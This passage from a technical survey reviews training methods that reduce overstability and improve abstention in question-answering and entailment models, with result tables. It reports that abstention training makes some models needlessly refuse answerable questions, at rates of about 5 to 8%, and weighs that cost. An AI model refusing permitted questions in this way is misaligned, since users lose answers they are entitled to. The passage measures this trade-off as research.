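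2. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for following the format, for acting on its own judgment and for responding correctly. A small further term, of at most 0.1 in either direction, favors shorter responses when the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question and longer ones when it fails on an answerable one.

For responding correctly, the model earns 1 point if it solves an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. It loses a point if it abstains on an answerable question, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Let q be the probability that a question is answerable and c the chance of solving it if it is. Answering then earns qc on average and abstaining earns (1 − q) − q, so abstaining pays only if

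q < 1 / (2 + c).

For c = 0.9, the model should abstain only if it is at least 66% sure that information is missing, so the penalty discourages it from refusing over slight doubts.

Gu and colleagues compared the method with plain reinforcement learning, which used only these points, and with a prompt telling the untrained model to check for missing information. The table divides the unanswerable questions into three groups, in percent:

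| Model and method | Abstained | Noticed but answered | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 18.6 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 52.7 | 3.8 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 12.0 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen, untrained | 21.1 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen, prompt | 65.8 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 5.8 | 30.6 |
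| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 0.5 | 27.1 |

(For Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives a higher detection rate than its table. With that rate, the middle figure would be 14.2.)

The middle column falls almost to zero with Judge-Then-Solve, partly because the format requires a model to abstain once it has labeled a question unanswerable. The change in the last column is more informative. Both models detected more gaps than before training. The DeepSeek model also detected far more than with the prompt, but the Qwen model detected no more than with the prompt and still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. Gu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so chance may account for some of the difference.

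#### The cost on answerable questions

Before Judge-Then-Solve training, the models answered every answerable question. Afterward, the DeepSeek model refused 7.6% of them and the Qwen model refused 5.3%. The share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Gu and colleagues call this trade-off mild, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often information is missing. Among 1,000 questions of which 50 are unanswerable, the trained DeepSeek model would correctly abstain on about 35 more than before, but would also refuse about 72 answerable ones. For both this model and the Qwen model, the gains outnumber the needless refusals only if at least about one question in ten is unanswerable. In medicine, the training might be worthwhile at a lower share, because an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal.

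#### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models typically needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to notice that information was missing. They therefore designed a reward that penalizes whatever follows. If a chain of reasoning has n sentences and first mentions the gap in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

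where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. If it writes 40 sentences its reward is about 0.63, but if it stops after 12 it is 0.92.

They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward. For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that combined accuracy with a penalty on total length. All three rewards improved abstention. With the new reward, reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. The penalty on total length shortened reasoning much more but lowered that accuracy by 9 points. These drops include both needless refusals and wrong answers, so they do not show how often the models refused answerable questions.

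Shorter reasoning does not explain the whole improvement. Rewarding only accuracy also made the models abstain more often, although their reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all three rewards gave credit for abstaining on them. That credit may have been enough to improve abstention, while the penalty mainly reduced how much the models wrote.

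## Which training methods reduce overstability?

Rewarding abstention teaches a model how to respond when a fact is missing. Researchers have also trained models against overstability more directly, using fragments, scrambled sentences, swapped names, and pairs of texts that differ in one detail. Each method reduced the error it targeted, but the methods differ in how much they lower accuracy on ordinary text and in whether the improvement extends to kinds of edits not used in training.

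### Uncertainty on fragments

Feng and colleagues used entropy training to make their networks uncertain on short fragments. Input reduction then left about five words of a SQuAD question instead of two, and accuracy on complete examples hardly changed.

A longer fragment is not necessarily a better one, because the extra words could be as arbitrary as the others. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with human readers:

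| Task | Human score on fragments, before | After | Chose the fragment over a random one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70% | 62.75% |
| VQA | 40.60% | 51.85% | 61.60% | 61.88% |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.66% | 32.37% | 42.31% | 50.62% |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.66% | 50.50% | 50.64% | 58.94% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.60% | 63.90% | 49.87% | 56.92% |

On SQuAD the readers' score rose by 20 points, though it stayed far below the 80.58 they had reached with full questions. Some of this gain must come from length alone, since five words of a question usually reveal more than two. Comparing the reduced questions with random fragments of the same length removes that effect, and readers' preference for the reduced questions also grew. For example, the question about whom the Broncos defeated in the AFC Championship game had shrunk to "Who the defeat the".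 After training it shrank to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which identifies the correct one of two opponents.

The improvement on SNLI was much smaller. By the rough measure used earlier, readers kept 43% of their advantage over guessing instead of 38%.

The training may also make a network too cautious. After training, the question about Tesla and Astor's money shrank to "spend Astor money on?". Most people would understand that fragment, but the network's confidence was only 0.52, compared with 0.91 on the word "did" before training. None of these tests changed a word in a complete question, so they are evidence of better behavior on fragments but do not show whether overstability fell.

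### Rejecting scrambled text

Gupta and colleagues first checked whether better calibration would stop RoBERTa from labeling scrambled sentences. On MNLI, three standard methods reduced its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But calibrating on ordinary text evidently did little to solve the problem, since the network kept 80% to 82% of its predictions when the words were out of order, compared with 82% before.

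They then compared three ways of rejecting such text. The first rejects any input on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The second adds entropy training on scrambled examples before applying the threshold. The third trains the model with an extra label, "invalid". For the last two, they applied all nine transformations to half of the training examples.

| Method | MNLI, accuracy on normal text | MNLI, nonsense detected | SST-2, accuracy on normal text | SST-2, nonsense detected |
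|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 87.31% | – | 94.04% | – |
| Threshold only | 83.40% | 57.95% | 90.37% | 35.79% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.11% | 89.22% | 92.66% | 95.41% |
| Extra label | 85.44% | 97.10% | 92.78% | 96.35% |

A confidence threshold alone did poorly because the network was almost as confident on nonsense as on normal text. The network trained with the extra label detected nearly all of the nonsense. Its accuracy fell by one or two percentage points on these two datasets and did not fall on SNLI.

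A network can learn this task by recognizing text that no person would write. That skill would not help it with "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?", a question that reads normally but that the paragraph does not answer. The method therefore addresses overstability only for edits that visibly damage the text.

### Swapped names

Welbl and colleagues trained on edits that leave a question readable. They replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 questions, labeled the altered questions "no answer", and minimized

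L(Ω) + λ L(Ω′),

where L is the usual training loss, Ω the ordinary questions and Ω′ the altered ones. The weight λ was 0.25. With data augmentation, they chose the new names at random. With adversarial training, they searched through up to 32 replacements for one that made the old answer more probable, and used an ordinary question if they found none.

The table shows how many questions a search could still attack with 32 or 256 replacements per round, and the F1 scores on unaltered questions.

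| BERT on SQuAD 2.0 | Attackable, 32 | Attackable, 256 | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Both methods made the errors much rarer, but a longer search still found many of them. Part of the reduction may come from the measure, which excludes questions the model already answers with "no answer". An augmented model probably gives that response to more of the uncertain questions, which were the easiest to attack. But scores on unaltered questions moved by only about five points, so this can explain only a small part of the drop.

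Augmentation lowered F1 by 4.9 points on answerable questions and raised it by 4.7 on unanswerable ones. These changes canceled out in the overall F1 score, which is roughly the average of the two columns before it because about half of the evaluation questions have no answer. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, augmentation would lower the overall score from about 77 to 73.

Some of this loss may come from wrong labels. An altered question can still have its original answer, and labeling it unanswerable teaches the model to refuse a question it could have answered. Augmentation does not always cause a loss, however. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, it reduced the share of attackable questions from 37.3% to 20.8% for a smaller BERT model, while F1 on answerable questions rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6.

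Training on random swaps worked better than adversarial training, which used the worst swaps that a search could find. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfitted to the attacks on the training questions. It also used fewer altered questions, because it skipped questions for which the search failed, and this may have contributed to its weaker results.

#### Passages with only one candidate answer

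Welbl and colleagues also tested whether this training counteracts type matching, a shortcut in which a model can find the answer from the words "how many" alone because the passage contains only one number. They trained BERT on questions about people, dates or numbers, paired with passages that contained only one candidate of the right type, and tested it on passages that contained several.

| F1 score | Person | Date | Number |
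|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate in training, standard training | 63.1 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| One candidate in training, with altered questions added | 66.6 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Training and test data mixed together | 78.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

The altered questions helped most with numbers, where F1 rose by 10.9 points. Training on them penalizes type matching, because a passage with one number appears both with a question whose answer is that number and with an altered question that has no answer. Both questions begin with "how many", so the model has to use other words to tell them apart.

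The gains closed a quarter to a third of the gap to the last row. But that gap is larger than the harm done by the one-sided data, because mixing the data also added easier passages with a single candidate to the test set.

### A guarantee against deletion

A search can show that a model fails, but finding no failure does not prove that none exists. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, looked for a proof. They wanted an entailment network to satisfy

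P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x,

where ŷ is the label predicted for the full text x. In other words, confidence must never rise when words disappear. They deleted words only from the premise. With standard training, one could remove at least 78% of the premise in a fifth of the SNLI test examples without lowering the network's confidence.

Their network compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other. It uses the comparison scores as weights for averaging the words, with the weights adding up to one. A program can calculate limits that cover all deletions at once:

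1. When a word disappears, the comparison scores of the others stay the same, and only the weights need rescaling. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the last one changes the others to 0.625 and 0.375.
2. Each number in the weighted average lies between the smallest and largest corresponding numbers of the individual words, whichever words remain. This gives a range for every number.
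3. The program passes these ranges through the remaining layers. If a layer computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2.
4. The final range gives an upper limit on the probability of the predicted label. If this limit does not exceed the original confidence, the property holds for that example.

This method, called interval bound propagation, can produce ranges that are too wide because it treats the numbers as independent. If a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b also lies between 0 and 1, but the method still uses a range of −1 to 2. A failed proof therefore does not mean that the network violates the property.

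Checking 300 SNLI examples took 3 seconds, compared with 505 seconds for a beam search and more than 12 hours for a nearly exhaustive one. This speed made it practical to use the limits in training too, by penalizing the network when the upper limit for the correct label exceeded its confidence on the full text. The table compares this method with others. "Verified" is the percentage of examples that the network labeled correctly and for which the program proved the property.

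| Training method | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | MNLI accuracy | MNLI verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 60.00 | 7.77 |
| Random deletions | 76.37 | 5.09 | 62.02 | 1.93 |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 58.74 | 0.45 |
| Entropy training | 77.32 | 5.82 | 60.74 | 8.83 |
| Training on the limits | 75.51 | 18.36 | 44.95 | 17.44 |

Training on the limits gave by far the most proofs, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 15 points. A network with more proofs did not necessarily satisfy the property more often. On SNLI sequences of up to 12 tokens, where Welbl, Huang and colleagues could try every deletion, the adversarially trained network was correct and satisfied the property in 31.9% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the network trained on the limits. The program could prove only 5.1% of the adversarially trained network's cases.

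The property may also be the wrong one to train for. A model can reasonably become more confident when a word that counts against its prediction is removed, such as "slow" in the earlier restaurant review. Welbl, Huang and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for words such as "somewhat" and consider them very rare in their data. But any text with mixed evidence could be an exception, and penalizing the model for reacting to such evidence may explain some of the lost accuracy.

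A more serious problem is that a completely overstable network can satisfy the property. The property only guarantees that confidence does not rise when premise words are deleted, and if a network ignores the premise, deleting those words never changes its confidence. Networks that see only the hypothesis can label about 69% of SNLI correctly, so a network that ignores the premise could have a verified accuracy of about 69%, far above any figure in the table.

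Other researchers have sought guarantees that predictions stay the same when the input is edited. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers replacing words with synonyms and changing characters. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers deleting a limited number of words, among other edits. A guarantee for deletions is useful if the deleted words are unimportant, but if one of them is "not", the guaranteed prediction may be overstable.

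### Rules about names and synonyms

The method in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* targets both overstability and brittleness by supplying knowledge about which words mean the same thing. It adjusts the model's probability p for each answer y to a question x:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(C Σ λₗ fₗ(x, y)).

Each rule fₗ compares the question with the sentence that contains the answer. The rule for names adds to the score when two names match and subtracts from it when they conflict, with learned weights for each pair. A similar rule covers synonyms and antonyms, and a small network compares the verbs. Two databases of word meanings, WordNet and ConceptNet, supply most of the relations. Each rule has a weight λₗ, and C sets the overall strength of the rules.

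Suppose a passage says that New York has been America's largest city since the 1790s and that Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. A model asked for the largest city in the 1780s might give New York a probability of 0.8 and Philadelphia 0.2. If the rules give a total of −1 for New York, because its decade conflicts with the one in the question, and +1 for Philadelphia, the adjusted probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. During training, the model learns from both the correct answers and these adjusted probabilities.

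The table shows F1 scores for one of the three models tested, an older network called Mnemonic Reader. The last two methods trained the model on ordinary examples, misleading sentences, unanswerable questions and synonym replacements.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Misleading sentences | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 76.5 | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial training | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
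| Adversarial examples and rules | 72.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

Adversarial training reduced overstability in Jia and Liang's sense but made the network slightly worse at handling synonyms, even though the training data included synonym replacements. The rules reduced overstability and improved the handling of synonyms, but lowered the score on ordinary questions by 3.7 points.

The test included only questions that had an answer, because most models had learned to pick "unanswerable" as a strategy. It therefore does not show whether the rules would make a model decline to answer after someone changed "America" to "Canada". The method also depends on software that extracts names and word relations. In 71 of 100 sampled errors, that software had missed words, split names incorrectly or found the wrong relation.

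### Pairs that differ in one detail

Another approach is to train a model on pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2019) uses about 1,670 SNLI examples, each with two revised premises and two revised hypotheses. Each revision changes either the premise or the hypothesis, but not both, and the label changes with it.

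When the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so cues in the hypothesis can no longer predict the label. A network that saw only hypotheses reached 69% accuracy when trained on ordinary SNLI data, but 44% when retrained on the original and revised examples together.

The table shows the accuracy of networks that saw both sentences.

| Training examples | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
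|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of data. The revisions raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on the original test. Even 500,000 ordinary examples did not match the gain on revised premises, though they gave the best result on revised hypotheses. More ordinary data is therefore a poor substitute for revisions when the training set lets a model ignore the premise.

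### Edits not seen in training

In most of these tests, the edits were of the same kind as those in training. The table shows what happened when they differed.

| Method | Edits in training | Edits or data in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Gupta and colleagues) | Shuffled words | Alphabetically sorted words | 99.6% detected |
| | Shuffled words | Half of the words deleted | 32.9% detected |
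| Data augmentation (Welbl and colleagues) | Swapped names | Swaps with new names | Attackable questions fell from 51.7% to 20.7% |
| | Swapped names | Misleading sentences | F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 |
| Rules, with BERT | Synonyms | Misleading sentences | F1 rose from 48.8 to 77.2 |
| | Misleading sentences and unanswerable questions | Synonyms | F1 fell from 73.1 to 66.1 |

Training against swapped names carried over well to names the model had not seen. Adversarial training also worked on new names, leaving 23.8% of questions attackable. This shows that the models did not just memorize a list of names, but they were tested on the same kind of edit they were trained on. The gain on misleading sentences was small, but it is better evidence of a general improvement. Welbl and colleagues did not report whether their trained models resisted part-of-speech swaps.

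For scrambled text, the kind of edit used in training made a large difference. Gupta and colleagues found that a network trained on one change of word order recognized other reorderings almost perfectly but missed most deletions. A network trained on deletions recognized 42% of crude translations and at least 83% of every other kind of nonsense. The network may have learned more general signs of damage from short, broken texts than it would have from reordered ones.

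The rules helped most when BERT was tested on a kind of edit it had not trained on. When BERT trained on synonym replacements without the rules, its score on misleading sentences stayed at 48.8. When it trained on misleading sentences and unanswerable questions without them, its score on synonyms fell to 26.4, a severe case of the trade-off between overstability and brittleness. Adding the rules prevented most of that loss. However, the rules already described both synonyms and conflicting names, so these edits were new only to the network.

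The evidence that entropy training and verified training reduce overstability is weaker. Feng and colleagues tested only fragments, and Welbl, Huang and colleagues tested only deletions. Longpre and colleagues' simplified version of entropy training lowered F1 on datasets from other sources.

Contrasting pairs have had mixed results on new data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding revisions improved accuracy on other datasets no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples did, and sometimes made models less robust on specially designed test examples. Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that revisions of SNLI examples helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. These results concern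 accuracy on new examples, so a model could still have become better at noticing edits.

A likely reason is that the revisions cover too few kinds of change. If every pair differed by a negation, a model could tell the two texts apart by detecting negations, and training would not encourage it to detect a changed name. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls this narrow learning "myopia", though its analysis rests on strongly simplified assumptions about how models extract features.

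To test the effect of variety, Joshi and He kept the training set at 700 original examples and 700 revisions but used more kinds of edit in the revisions, and accuracy on MNLI rose. This suggests that a few hundred varied edits can help more than many similar ones. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) therefore generates questions that differ from the originals in many ways, then filters them. In *CORE* (2022), Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues used naturally occurring text to guide a language model's edits. The resulting examples improved accuracy on new entailment and sentiment data more than other augmentation methods did.
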